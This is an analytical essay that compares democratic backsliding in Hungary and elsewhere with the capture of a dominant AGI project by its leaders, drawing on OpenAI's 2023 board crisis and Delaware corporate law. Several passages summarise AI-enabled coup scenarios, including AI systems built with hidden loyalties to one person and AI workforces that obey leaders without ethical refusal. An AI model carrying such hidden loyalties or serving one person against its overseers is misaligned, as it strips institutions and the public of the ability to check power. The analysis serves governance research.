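# Where the comparison between democratic backsliding and the capture of a dominant AGI project breaks down

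## What is democratic backsliding, and what would it mean for an AGI project to be captured?

Democratic backsliding is the weakening of a democracy's institutions from within, usually by an elected government and in small steps. Political scientists use the term for countries such as Hungary and Turkey, where leaders who had won office fairly went on to disable the courts, broadcasters and election authorities that could restrain them. People who worry about the concentration of power in artificial intelligence sometimes apply the idea to a dominant project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Such a project would be a company, government programme or consortium whose AI is far ahead of everyone else's. Various people and bodies would be responsible for restraining its leader, and the fear is that the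 leader could remove those restraints one at a time, as some presidents and prime ministers have done.

### Backsliding, aggrandizement and coups

Many scholars start from political scientist Nancy Bermeo's definition in *On Democratic Backsliding* (2016), which describes backsliding as any state-led weakening or removal of the political institutions that sustain a democracy. Bermeo found the term too broad to be of much use on its own, so she divided it into six varieties. Blatant election-day fraud had become rarer since the Cold War, as had classic coups, in which soldiers or other state elites illegally oust the sitting executive. Executive coups, in which an elected leader suspends the constitution all at once, had also become rarer. Bermeo counted five in democracies during the 1990s and only one, in Niger, between 2000 and 2013. The other three varieties persisted or grew. They were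 coups whose makers promise early elections, the slow manipulation of elections, and what she named executive aggrandizement.

Bermeo's definition of backsliding therefore includes coups. Many later writers use the term only for the gradual forms, which are the only ones that matter for the comparison with an AGI project.

In executive aggrandizement, an elected leader weakens the checks on executive power one by one. A check is any person, body or rule that can stop, reverse or punish a leader's decision. Unlike a coup, which quickly replaces the executive or suspends the constitution, aggrandizement leaves the same leader in place and may take years. Bermeo treats legality as its defining feature. Each change either goes to some sort of vote or comes as a lawful decree from a freely elected official, so the leader can present it as the will of the people. Her main illustration is Turkey,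 where Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's party passed more than five hundred laws in its first two years in office. Constitutional changes that voters approved in a 2010 referendum let the president name fourteen of the seventeen judges on the Constitutional Court.

Aggrandizement often comes with what Bermeo calls strategic election manipulation. Incumbents pack the electoral commission, spend public money on their own campaigns, restrict the opposition's access to the media and rewrite the voting rules, all long before polling day and mostly without breaking the law. Election observers find this much harder to detect than ballot stuffing.

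Bermeo does not reduce these processes to a checklist, but her account of them yields a template with five parts:

1. The leader holds office lawfully and can point to a mandate.
2. The leader removes checks in small steps, most of them legal.
3. Loyalists take over the referee posts, that is, the courts, election commissions, audit offices and regulators that are supposed to apply the rules neutrally.
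4. Elections continue, on ground that the leader has tilted.
5. The opposition could still win.

Backsliding differs from plain dictatorship in that the opposition can still win, and Bermeo's cautious optimism rests on that possibility. While some electoral competition survives, she wrote, "power can be clawed back". One of her examples, from the end of 2015, was Venezuela, where the opposition had just won a supermajority in the legislature. That example now looks weaker, because the government spent the next two years stripping the legislature of its powers. Hungary is a better test of her claim, because the opposition there won control of the government.

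### Hungary, 2010 to 2026

Before Viktor Orbán changed Hungary's constitution, his party, Fidesz, won an election under a law that inflated its majority. The law, which Hungary's parties had negotiated in 1989, gave the largest party a far larger share of the seats than of the vote. In 1994 the Socialists won 54 per cent of the seats with 33 per cent of the vote. Together with their Liberal partners they had enough seats to change the constitution, and to calm fears about this they added a clause requiring four-fifths of parliament to agree before anyone could write a new one. In 2010 Fidesz won 68 per cent of the seats with 53 per cent of the vote, which gave it more than the two-thirds majority needed for ordinary constitutional amendments. The Princeton sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele, in *How Viktor Orbán Wins* (2022), calls this Hungary's last free and fair election. Orbán amended the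 constitution twelve times in his first year, and one of the early amendments repealed the four-fifths clause, which a two-thirds vote was enough to repeal.

The government then drafted a new constitution behind closed doors, gave parliament nine days to debate it and passed it on a party-line vote. Parliament adopted the text on 18 April 2011, and it came into force on 1 January 2012 (Eurozine, *Towards an illiberal democracy*). Hundreds of new laws accompanied it. Many of the important ones were "cardinal" laws, which only a two-thirds majority could change. Such rules normally push parties towards consensus, but Pablo Hispán, reporting for the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe in *Observation of the parliamentary elections in Hungary* (2026), concluded that here they let the governing majority lock in its preferences against any future government. In *Disabling the constitution*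 (2012), Bánkuti, Halmai and Scheppele had already described a government that had given itself as much room for manoeuvre as possible while entrenching its power, policies and people.

According to Hispán, successive two-thirds majorities filled posts in the courts and supervisory bodies, including the Constitutional Court, the Curia (Hungary's supreme court), the prosecution service, the State Audit Office and the Media Council. None of these bodies disappeared, and some kept doing part of their job. During the 2026 campaign the Curia found several times that public broadcasters had violated the rules on equal treatment, but civil society groups told Hispán's delegation that the Constitutional Court annulled those judgments. The constitutional scholar Gábor Halmai, in *The rise and fall of constitutionalism in Hungary* (2018), describes a "constitutional counter-revolution" that greatly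 weakened the rule of law without restoring either the single-party state or the police state.

Orbán's government brought the media under control mainly through financial pressure, in a sequence Scheppele describes. In 2010 it withdrew state advertising from critical outlets and threatened to end its contracts with private companies that kept advertising there. In 2011 it set up a media council, controlled by Fidesz, that could impose ruinous fines. As the outlets lost revenue, their value fell, Orbán's friends bought them cheaply, and the state advertising came back. After the 2018 election, loyal owners "donated" more than five hundred outlets to a single foundation, the Central European Press and Media Foundation. Orbán did not need to jail journalists, and from abroad the outlets' failures looked like the ordinary troubles of newspapers in the internet age.

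Hungary's Law CCIII of 2011 wrote the boundaries of every constituency into a cardinal law. The smallest constituencies had about 60,000 voters and the largest about 90,000, and the larger ones were in areas where the left was strong. According to a study that Scheppele cites, equal numbers of votes for Fidesz and for the left would have given Fidesz ten more seats. The Electoral Integrity Project's *Elections in Hungary free and fair is much more than election day* lists other changes. They replaced two-round constituency contests with a single round, added "winner compensation" on the party lists, and gave citizenship and the vote to 450,000 ethnic Hungarians in neighbouring countries, who were known to favour Fidesz. In 2014 and 2018 Fidesz won supermajorities with less than half the vote. In 2022 it faced a united opposition and still won 68 per cent of the seats. Scheppele concluded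 that as long as Orbán controlled the election rules, he "can remain in power indefinitely".

Viktor Orbán controlled Hungary's parliament through his party, Fidesz, which had a two-thirds majority. In 2024 parliament redrew more than a third of the single-member constituencies without involving an independent body, and in 2025 it abolished limits on campaign spending. Seven members of the National Election Commission had been elected to nine-year terms by a two-thirds vote of parliament. During the campaign, the government and Fidesz together received about 65 per cent of the news airtime on the main public television channel. Péter Magyar's opposition party, Tisza, received 29 per cent, and most of that coverage was negative.

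But Orbán lost the election on 12 April 2026. Political Capital's *Hungarian Citizen Election Report* (2026) reports that Tisza won 53.2 per cent of the vote and 141 of the 199 seats, while Fidesz and its Christian Democratic ally won 38.6 per cent and 52 seats, on a record turnout of 79.56 per cent. Orbán conceded the same night, and parliament elected Magyar prime minister on 9 May. Observers from ODIHR, the election-monitoring office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, and their partners found that voters had a genuine choice but that there was "no level playing field" (*Statement of Preliminary Findings and Conclusions*, 2026).

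The tilt did not fail by accident. Winner compensation and single-round constituencies rewarded whichever party came first, and from 2014 to 2022 that had always been Fidesz. In 2026 most of the small opposition parties stood aside, the voters who wanted a change gathered behind Tisza, and the machinery paid out to the other side. Scheppele, in *How Viktor Orbán Loses* (2026), sees the outcome this way too: Magyar overcame the rigged system and then used it against its maker. Discontent with the economy, and a scandal over a presidential pardon, did the rest. Her forecast of 2022 was wrong about the outcome, though hardly about the obstacles, since it took sixteen years, an economic slump and a defector from Orbán's own camp to clear them. (The European Union had also withheld part of Hungary's funding since 2022.)

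Winning office did not by itself undo the earlier steps. The election commissioners' terms run until September 2031 unless parliament changes the law or they leave early. *Can Péter Magyar Restore Hungary's Democracy?* argues more generally that a supermajority does not erase years of autocratic capture. The supermajority still helped, because with a bare majority Tisza could not have changed the cardinal laws and would have had to govern through Orbán's rules and alongside his appointees.

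### What capture of a project would be

An AGI project is captured when a person or small group gains control of it and the people meant to oversee it can no longer correct or reverse that control. A chief executive who makes nearly every decision has not captured the project if the board could still dismiss them and the dismissal would take effect. Capture does not require a crime or even bad intentions. The chief executive also need not be the one who gains control. Two directors and a head of research could capture a project, as could a senior official in a government programme.

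Even insiders may not know whether a project has reached that point, because a check that nobody has used for years may no longer work. Hungarians faced similar uncertainty about whether elections could still remove Orbán. Opposition voters failed to remove him in 2022 but succeeded in 2026.

"Capture" here refers to the capture of an AGI project, which is easy to confuse with other uses of the word. "Regulatory capture" means that an industry has gained control of its regulator. Hispán uses "State capture" to mean Fidesz's hold on public institutions in Hungary.

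Capture also differs from a project, or its leader, seizing the state, which is the main subject of the literature on AI-enabled coups. The fullest treatment is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought. It examines how one person or a small group could use advanced AI to take over a country, and identifies three dangers. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI that openly obeys them alone. Developers could build AI with hidden loyalties. A handful of people could keep exclusive access to the most powerful capabilities, such as hacking, weapons design and political strategy.

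Capture and coup can each occur without the other. A general who orders autonomous weapons to occupy the capital has staged a coup without capturing any AI project. A chief executive who has escaped the control of the board, the investors and the regulators may be content to run the company and leave the government alone. But in one of Forethought's illustrative scenarios, capture leads to a coup. The US government puts a Dr Nathan Reeves in charge of a single national AI project. He gradually replaces the human researchers with AI systems that answer only to him, then has them build a hidden loyalty to himself into every later system, including those that the military buys. Robots surround the White House only at the end. By the definition above, Reeves has captured the project well before then, while the President still holds office and the country still looks like a democracy, and the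 coup would not have happened if the project's overseers had been able to stop him at that stage.

These overseers vary from project to project. In a typical company, the chief executive runs the project day to day, and a board of directors appoints the chief executive, can dismiss them and approves the largest decisions. Some companies add a mission trust or non-profit foundation to protect a stated public aim, usually by choosing some or all of the directors. Investors supply money and, depending on the terms they negotiated, may vote for directors or hold contractual vetoes. Staff build the systems and can object, talk to the press or leave. Outside the company, regulators enforce whatever law applies. In a government programme, a minister or agency head sits above the director, and a legislature controls the budget. Most projects also have internal referees, such as a safety committee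 that decides whether a model is fit for release, or auditors who examine how the company trained it.

### The case for the comparison

Bermeo wrote about states and did not extend her analysis to companies. The extension is still persuasive, which is easiest to see by imagining a series of decisions at a dominant AGI project.

The chief executive limits access to the strongest model to a short list of people, to keep foreign spies from stealing it. A few months later the chair of the safety committee retires, and a trusted deputy of the chief executive takes the post. The internal audit team moves to a new department to avoid duplicated work. Some engineers ask that the next AI system, which will replace senior researchers, refuse unethical orders as well as illegal ones, and management replies that this would reduce productivity too much. (This step comes from Forethought, which uses it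 to show how an AI workforce could become overly obedient to a company's leaders.) The outside auditors then lose access to the training data, again for security.

A chief executive would normally have the authority to make each of these decisions, and a well-run company might make any of them for the reason given. By the end of the sequence, however, the only people who know enough to contradict the chief executive are members of an inner circle who owe their positions to him or her.

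The order of the steps matters as much as their number. In Hungary, repealing the four-fifths clause cleared the way for the new constitution. The cardinal laws that came with it included an electoral law that helped produce the next supermajority. The capture of a project can follow a similar sequence. Once the safety committee has a friendly chair, it will not object when the auditors lose their access, and once they have lost it, the board will not receive reports that might lead it to replace the chair. A step that removes the power to object to later steps therefore deserves more attention than its size suggests.

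Bermeo's explanation of why opponents struggle to resist backsliding also applies to an AGI project with little adjustment. She argues that slow erosion lacks the "bright spark" that ignites an effective call to action. Changes to electoral boundaries or a commission's membership seem too arcane to bring people into the streets, and changes to an audit team's reporting line will seem more arcane still. A government can dismiss the judges and journalists who do protest as special interests defending their own position, and management can likewise dismiss protesting safety staff as people who want a bigger budget or never wanted the product to ship.

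A bad purpose is also hard to prove, because healthy democracies change their electoral and media laws all the time, and healthy companies reorganise just as routinely. Often there may be no bad purpose to prove. Bermeo points out that leaders who expand their own power are frequently acting in self-defence. The three elected presidents before Rafael Correa of Ecuador had all been driven from office early, and Correa's attacks on the press and the legislature were a predictable response. A chief executive would have a similar motive to prevent their own removal if they had already survived one attempt by the board, or if they sincerely believed that any rival in charge of the technology would be more reckless.

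Bermeo also points out that some of the institutions backsliding leaders attack deserve criticism, and that people who defend a corrupt legislature lose credibility even when they are right about the danger. In an AGI project, a safety committee may be slow, badly informed or captive to one faction, and a board may be incompetent. Staff who stand up for such a body will end up defending its worst decisions.

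Popular support makes all this harder to resist. In Bermeo's account, aggrandizement takes hold where a majority in favour of it is already forming. The leader of a dominant project will have been successful, and much of the staff and most of the investors will have grown rich from that success, or expect to. When the chief executive asks them for a little more discretion, they have reasons to agree that have nothing to do with fear.

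So the lawful leader, the small legal steps and the loyal referees all have plausible counterparts inside a project. Forethought comes close to this comparison but does not draw it. It applies the word "backsliding" to heads of state, who work within the political system to remove the checks on their power. It discusses how advanced AI would help them with legal loopholes and election strategy, and would give them AI subordinates that never refuse an order. It treats what happens inside an AI project separately, as a concentration of access to capabilities.

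They describe two causes of that concentration. First, as AI grows more dangerous, companies restrict who may use it, and a chief executive can demand an exemption. Second, once AI can do AI research, the company no longer needs the human researchers who had to have access to do their work. The checks weaken because the people who provided them have been locked out or have lost their jobs, without anyone having to abolish a court or pack a commission. This mechanism differs from the one Bermeo described in Turkey and Ecuador, though a chief executive could use both.

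The two parts of the template that concern elections fit an AGI project worst. Orbán lost power because he had skewed elections in his favor but not abolished them, so eight million people could still vote against him. An AGI project has no comparable electorate.

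## Who can remove a project's leader when there are no voters?

Elections matter in a backsliding state for three reasons. They give the leader a mandate to cite when weakening a court or a regulator. They preserve a risk that the leader will lose office. They also give opponents a date to prepare for and a result that everyone learns at the same time, so people who would not act alone can act together.

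In an ordinary company, the nearest thing to a mandate comes from the shareholders. They elect the directors, who appoint the chief executive. The legal scholar Franklin Gevurtz, in *The Complex Dualisms of Corporations and Democracy*, quotes a Delaware judge who called the shareholder vote "the ideological underpinning upon which the legitimacy of directorial power rests". The judge was ruling against directors who had tried to stop a dissident shareholder from winning control of their board.

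The risk of removal and the fixed date are harder to replace. *How Aspiring Autocrats Exit* (Corrales and Stokes, 2026) identifies 27 cases of democratic erosion in 22 countries since 1999. In 20 of them, the leader left office before completing a transition to authoritarian rule. Six of those leaders lost a bid for re-election, and six reached a term limit. The only clear case of a party forcing out its own leader is South Africa in 2018, when the African National Congress made President Jacob Zuma resign, and Corrales and Stokes attribute even that route to electoral pressure. Impeachment has achieved little, because the leader's party usually controls the legislature and part of the public sees removal as close to a coup. Protests between elections have rarely driven a leader out, although they did in Ukraine in 2014.

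So twelve of the twenty departures depended on a scheduled vote or on a rule that kept the leader from standing in one, and a chief executive ordinarily faces neither.

### How often do countries reverse backsliding?

Researchers at V-Dem, a University of Gothenburg institute that scores countries on how democratic they are, call it a "U-turn" when a country's score falls substantially and then recovers in reaction to the fall. Ghana's 1981 coup and its democratisation from 1992 do not count as a U-turn, because the coup's leader had by then ruled almost unopposed for a decade. *When Autocratization is Reversed* (Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues, 2024), the working paper that introduced the idea, found 98 U-turns in 65 countries between 1900 and 2022. They made up 48 per cent of all declines, and 70 per cent of those in the last thirty years. The published version of 2025 gives 52 and 73 per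 cent, according to Jezebel's *Study*, which quotes its abstract.

These rates include countries that were never democracies, so a dictatorship that becomes harsher and then relaxes can count as a U-turn. A better sample for comparison with backsliding is the 99 declines that began in democracies between 1900 and 2023, which Marina Nord and Staffan Lindberg analysed in a V-Dem policy brief of January 2025. Democracy broke down in roughly 80 per cent of them. It later returned through a U-turn in 46 per cent of the 99, and in 42 per cent of those that began after 1993, although the outcome of about a quarter of these recent cases was still open. Countries that recovered usually halted and reversed the decline within about five years of its start. With the possible exception of Bolivia, no democracy that broke down had returned to its former level after a decline lasting more than ten years.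 Hungary, where Fidesz governed for sixteen years, would be an exception if it recovers fully.

The most serious criticism is that recent recoveries rarely last. *The Myth of Democratic Resilience* (Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr, 2025) examines 68 cases between 1900 and 2022 in which a country returned to about its earlier score, and finds that 36 of them began and ended as non-democracies. Among the countries that did return to democracy, more than four in five of those that recovered before 1994 held their regained level for five years. Nearly 90 per cent of those that recovered since then did not, and the two that did, Mali and Malawi, both stopped being democracies in the sixth year. After a recovery, loyalists of the old government stay in their posts, and new leaders discover that they like the powers they inherited. In Zambia, Hakainde Hichilema won in 2021 as the candidate of restored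 democracy, and his government has since kept opposition parties from organising. V-Dem's *Democracy Report 2026* also treats Zambia as a sign of how fragile U-turns can be, even though ten of the eighteen countries now becoming more democratic are U-turns.

This criticism also applies to an AGI project. If a board dismisses a chief executive who has weakened the safety committee and restricted access to the strongest model, the successor will inherit the weak committee and the restricted access, and will have a strong incentive to keep them.

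U-turn rates do not isolate the effect of elections, since courts, protests and foreign pressure also play a part. According to the V-Dem brief, clean elections mattered in almost half of the U-turns between 2000 and 2023. Incumbents' election results measure the risk from voters more directly. Hern and Jacob's *When Do Autocratizing Incumbents Lose Elections?* covers 105 elections between 1995 and 2024 in which a leader or party that was eroding democracy sought another term. The incumbents lost 29 per cent of them, including 22 of 54 (41 per cent) in countries that were still democracies and 8 of 51 (16 per cent) in countries that had become autocracies. Even a backsliding leader who controls the courts and television therefore faces a substantial chance of losing office every few years. A company's shareholders, directors, staff or customers would have to pose a similar risk to its leader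 to take the place of voters.

### Shareholders, directors and customers

Gevurtz calls shareholder democracy a system of vote buying, because people enter the electorate by buying shares and gain more votes by buying more. He tests this by asking why employees have no vote. They often have more at stake than the typical shareholder, and the company would earn nothing without them, but they get a vote only if they buy stock. He considers this system worse than a poll tax, which at least does not give extra votes to people who pay extra.

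Those who do hold votes seldom use them against the people in charge. A company normally spends its own money to collect votes for its current board's nominees, while challengers pay for their own campaign. Contested elections are therefore rare, and Gevurtz concludes that a self-perpetuating oligarchy controls most of the largest corporations. Dissatisfied shareholders usually sell their shares and leave. The closest equivalent to an electoral defeat is a takeover, in which someone who expects to run the company better buys enough stock to control it. Founders who hold shares with extra votes can block that too.

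Shareholders are also a weak check because of their motives. They will remove a chief executive who loses their money, but they have little reason to remove one who disables a safety committee and makes them richer. Voters are somewhat similar. Nord and Lindberg report that in the rare cases where a democracy survives an attempt at autocracy, the leader has typically made some serious mistake, such as mismanaging the economy. Discontent with the economy also helped bring down Orbán in Hungary. Both groups punish failure and protect institutions mostly as a by-product, which is little help against the leader of a dominant AGI project, who would by assumption be succeeding.

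A company's directors can dismiss its chief executive at a meeting, without having to win an election. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) explains that investors in start-ups that rely on venture capital usually take board seats and use them to influence the hiring and firing of senior managers. In principle, this makes a chief executive far easier to remove than a president. Corrales and Stokes found that impeachment is among the least effective ways of removing a backsliding leader, whereas a company's board needs no trial and may need only a simple majority.

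But most of the people whom an AGI project affects would be neither its shareholders nor its directors. Gevurtz argues that the people who run a corporation can be answerable to those they affect by one of three routes:

- those people have a vote in the corporation's own government;
- they can refuse to deal with it and so escape its decisions;
- an elected government can intervene when refusing is no real protection.

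Customers can refuse to buy, which works well where several firms sell much the same thing. Gevurtz thinks this choice becomes illusory in concentrated markets, or where customers have little bargaining power or poor information. A dominant project would have a large lead over every rival, so anyone who left it would have to accept a much weaker system. Customers would also know very little about who chairs the safety committee. Refusing to buy does nothing for people the company harms without selling them anything.

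Gevurtz uses the English East India Company as an example of a company that answered only to its own electorate. Its shareholders in England elected its governing board. In Bengal it collected taxes, often by torture, and its policies helped turn a drought into a famine that killed more than ten million people. The people of Bengal had no vote in the company and no practical way to avoid the company. By the early nineteenth century its private army was twice the size of the British army. Parliament could have intervened, but at various times a quarter of its members owned the company's stock. The government took over the company's rule in India only in the second half of the century, after the company had brutally suppressed a revolt by its own troops.

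### OpenAI, November 2023

The most informative test of these substitutes so far took place at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, over five days in November 2023. A non-profit board governed the company, and investors could not vote on its members. The six directors included the chief executive, Sam Altman, and the president, Greg Brockman. On Friday 17 November the other directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them and that this had made their job harder. They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he quit the same day. Fan and Nguyen, who reconstruct the events, report that only one other manager, the chief technology officer Mira Murati, knew of the dismissal in advance. The board made her interim chief executive, then replaced her on Sunday with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming service Twitch.

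By Saturday the board reportedly wanted Altman back, because investors and employees were pressing for his return. On Monday Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group there. The same day, OpenAI employees sent the board an open letter threatening to follow the two men to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated both and resigned. They said Microsoft had assured them of a job for everyone. Around 500 people, including several executives, signed at first, and more than 700 had signed by the afternoon (Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023)). By the end of the day 747 of the 770 employees had signed, and three directors were still holding out, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023).

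The signatories also alleged that when OpenAI's executives urged the directors to step down, the directors replied that letting the company be destroyed would be consistent with its mission. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) carried this account from the Associated Press, which could not confirm that every signature came from an employee. One signatory, the researcher Noam Brown, wrote publicly that unless Altman and Brockman returned, there would be "no OpenAI left to govern".

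The directors gave in on Tuesday night. Altman returned as chief executive and Brockman as president. Bret Taylor, whom the staff had named in their letter, became chairman of a new board. Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined him, and Adam D'Angelo was the only director to stay from the board that had dismissed Altman. Neither Altman nor Brockman received a seat, though Altman rejoined the board later.

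The leader returned after 97 per cent of the staff objected to the board removing him. This can be read as something like an electoral mandate, but a result that high would raise suspicion in an election, and the staff may have had reasons to sign besides supporting him. They signed by name, on a list that their managers had joined early, and there was only one candidate. Most also had money at stake, because part of their pay was a share in the company's future profits, which would have been worth little if the company had collapsed.

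Another reading is that the staff's opinion mattered much less than the board's dependence on them. The directors needed people to build the models and money to run them, and Microsoft had offered to hire all the staff at once. According to South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*, investors were also still trying to bring Altman back on Monday, and Microsoft had signalled that it would not object. On this reading, a threat of mass resignation could restrain any leader, including Altman if the staff turned against him.

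This second account explains more. In a real voting system, the directors would have lost because a majority opposed them. Instead, they had to choose between giving in and running a company without its staff, and Microsoft's offer of jobs did much to make the threat to leave credible. Voters don't need a rival employer for their votes to count. If this account is right, the check should also weaken as a company comes to need fewer of its staff, for instance because AI does their work.

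But this check protected the leader. The board had the legal power to dismiss him, and three of the four directors who used it lost their seats. By the definition of capture, a dismissal that lasts only five days is a bad sign. It doesn't prove capture, because the new directors were not Altman's employees and could still dismiss him. Staff and investors might also have sided with the old board if its accusation had been clearer. It had given them little to judge, since "not consistently candid" could describe anything from a trivial omission to a serious deception.

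The staff organised in a weekend because the board's announcement gave them all a date and a shared signal. Bermeo pointed out that slow erosion provides no such moment. In November 2023 the only sudden act was the board's attempt to check the leader, so the signal rallied people to his side.

### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman offered a general theory of such conflicts in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Unhappy members of an organisation can leave, which he called exit, or they can stay and try to change it, which he called voice. A believable threat to leave gives a complaint its force. But when leaving is easy, people complain less, and those who care most about quality are often the first to go, which deprives the rest of their most effective critics. Some rulers welcome such departures, and Hirschman noted that those in power in Latin America had long encouraged their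 opponents to go into voluntary exile.

OpenAI's staff protested in 2023 and threatened to quit, and the threat worked, so almost none of them had to leave. But in the resignations of autumn 2026, people left one at a time, and their employers learned of their objections too late to bargain over them. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, resigned in September and left the industry, as BNN Bloomberg's *They're playing with our lives* (2026) reports. He accused both companies of playing with people's lives in a race to build AI that can improve itself. In early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, also quit and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports in *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026).

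Neither man was protesting against a leader who had escaped control, so these cases bear only indirectly on capture, but they do show how objectors behave. According to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity there would have vested. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but he feared that it would, because companies under pressure to race "skip steps in the oversight process". Someone who gives up a large sum over a compromise that has not happened yet is the kind of person overseers would want inside the company if it does happen.

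However, Coxon's resignation post reached more people than any internal memo could have, with over 115 million views by Mills's count. It also prompted Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, to reply that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Exit can therefore strengthen voice for a while. The effect probably fades, since a former employee knows less about the company each month and can no longer refuse to do particular work.

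In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, published in October 2026, the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio (2026) urged researchers who care about safety to leave. He addressed the letter to people he had trained and people who had trained on his work. He began by saying that for years he had played down the danger through motivated reasoning, so that he could keep doing work he loved. If that happens to most researchers who stay, a company loses fewer critics through departures than Hirschman's theory would suggest, because many of those who left would have stopped objecting anyway.

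A single resignation probably does remove one of the people most likely to object, and the loss is worse if the leader is aiming at capture. Each principled departure leaves the remaining staff more loyal on average, without the leader having to dismiss anyone. Bengio's point weakens this argument but doesn't defeat it, since Hubinger's reply shows that at least some people keep objecting from inside. The effect would be different if many people together threatened to leave unless a stated condition was met, while the company still needed them. OpenAI's staff did this in 2023 in support of their chief executive, but no staff of a leading AI company has yet done it to restrain one.

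A politician who leaves the ruling party can also appeal to voters. Péter Magyar left Orbán's camp, took over an opposition party and asked voters to choose it. People who leave an AI company can found a rival, as former OpenAI employees did with Anthropic, and a rival is the closest thing a market has to an opposition party. It can win away customers and researchers, but it cannot take over the project its founders left. If that project is already far ahead, the rival may not be able to catch up.

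### A leader without a mandate

On balance, the lack of voters makes capture easier. Shareholders care mainly about returns, customers have no comparable alternative, and staff depend on the leader for their income. Directors can remove the leader at once, but the decision may be reversed within a week if staff and investors side with the leader. None of these groups has a fixed date for reconsidering the leader's position, and a company has no equivalent of the elections at which backsliding incumbents have faced a 41 per cent chance of defeat in countries that were still democracies.

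A leader whom nobody elected does, however, have less legitimacy. When Erdoğan remade Turkey's Constitutional Court, he could point to the voters who had approved the change in a referendum. A chief executive who dismantles a safety committee can point to the board's consent or the staff's enthusiasm, but neither means much to people outside the company. If a legislature or regulator then steps in, nobody can accuse it of overturning an election, which is part of what makes impeachment so difficult. The public might well side with the government, which it often would not do against a president it had chosen.

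This disadvantage matters only while the leader needs the consent of outsiders. It would disappear if the project gained a decisive advantage, a lead so large that no outside body, including a government, could force it to comply. Until then, the disadvantage improves the prospects of Gevurtz's third route, intervention by an elected government. But Gevurtz warns that the people who run a corporation also decide how to spend its money on influencing that government.

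## Can courts outside the company do the work of courts inside a state?

Leaders who weaken a democracy by legal steps need somebody to confirm that the steps are legal, so they usually go after the courts early. An independent constitutional court can strike down a new electoral law or stop a president from standing for a third term. Orbán and Erdoğan filled the seats with friendly judges, who can approve such measures and overrule judges on other courts who still resist, as Hungary's Constitutional Court reportedly did when the Curia ruled against the public broadcasters.

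The leader of an AGI project might put a deputy in charge of its safety committee, but could not add seats to the court that judges the company. In the United States, the law of the state where a company incorporates governs relations among its managers, directors and shareholders, and most large companies have long chosen Delaware. Delaware's governor nominates the state's judges, including those on its Supreme Court, and the state senate confirms them.

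Gevurtz argues that this separation lets judges police company elections more strictly than public ones. An American judge asked to strike down electoral boundaries that favour one party lives under the government those elections produce, and often has a party leaning. Any ruling based on a vague standard such as "unfair" will look partisan, so judges look for clear-cut rules, which many kinds of manipulation don't break. A judge hearing a dispute between a mining company's directors and shareholders seldom has such a bias, and so can ask whether the directors behaved fairly. Gevurtz jokes that we might need judges from another planet, or an AI, to apply the company rules to public elections.

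US law is also stricter about lying in corporate elections than in political ones. Federal rules forbid material falsehoods in campaigns for shareholders' votes, and the Supreme Court lets shareholders sue over violations. Gevurtz thinks a similar ban on falsehoods by candidates for public office would probably be unconstitutional.

### Schnell and Blasius

*Schnell v. Chris-Craft Industries, Inc.* (1971), decided by the Delaware Supreme Court, concerned the date of a shareholder meeting. Dissatisfied shareholders of Chris-Craft planned to run their own candidates for the board at the annual meeting, which the by-laws set for 11 January 1972. In October 1971, after the group had filed its intention with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US stock market regulator, the directors amended the by-laws and moved the meeting forward to 8 December, which gave the challengers less time.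 The directors also resisted handing over the list of shareholders, so the challengers did not know whose votes to seek.

A new Delaware statute allowed directors to change the meeting date, and Chris-Craft's management argued that it had strictly complied with the law. Four weeks after the shareholders sued, the court restored the January meeting, writing that "inequitable action does not become permissible simply because it is legally possible."

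Under this principle, a leader who erodes checks by legal means loses their main defence, that a vote or law authorised each change. Chris-Craft's directors had the authority too, but they lost because the judges also considered their purpose in using it.

Directors with better motives lost in *Blasius Industries, Inc. v. Atlas Corporation* (Delaware Court of Chancery, 1988). Blasius, an investment company, owned 9.1 per cent of the mining company Atlas and wanted it to borrow heavily and pay the money out to shareholders. On 30 December 1987 Blasius began asking the other shareholders to enlarge the board from seven seats to fifteen, the most that Atlas's charter allowed, and to fill the new seats with eight named people, who would have been a majority. The next day the directors added two seats and filled them with their own choices, which left Blasius only six seats to win, too few for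 a majority. Atlas's chief executive had written in his diary two months earlier that his advisers agreed "we must dilute these people down".

Chancellor William Allen accepted that the directors sincerely feared the plan would do great harm to Atlas, and their bankers later concluded that it could end in bankruptcy. He voided the two appointments anyway. For ordinary business decisions, Delaware judges follow the "business judgment rule" and defer to directors who act honestly and with due care. Allen held that this deference ends when a board acts mainly to stop a shareholder vote from taking effect, because the directors are then deciding how much power they should have over the people who elect them. Such a board must show a "compelling justification", and a belief that it knows better than the shareholders who should sit on the board is not enough.

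Allen declined to ban such acts outright because he could not foresee every case. His ruling protected the vote, but the challenger, Blasius, failed to win the support of a majority of the shares, and the old board stayed in office.

In *Coster v. UIP Companies, Inc.* (2023), the Delaware Supreme Court combined both cases into a single test. UIP, a property services company, had two equal owners who could not agree on directors. One of them, Marion Coster, asked a court to appoint a custodian with full control of the company. The directors responded by selling a one-third stake to a long-serving employee for $41,289.67, which cut her share from a half to a third and ended the deadlock. Under the court's test, a board that interferes with a vote must first show that it faced a real threat to an important corporate interest and did not act selfishly. It must then show that its response went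 no further than necessary and neither deprived shareholders of a vote nor coerced them. UIP's board passed because appointing a custodian would have let clients cancel contracts the company depended on.

The outcome matters for an AGI project because its directors could point to threats of this kind more easily than most directors could. They could argue, for instance, that a new board would let a dangerous model leak or would lose the military's confidence. A judge would have to decide whether the threat was genuine while knowing much less about the technology than the directors do.

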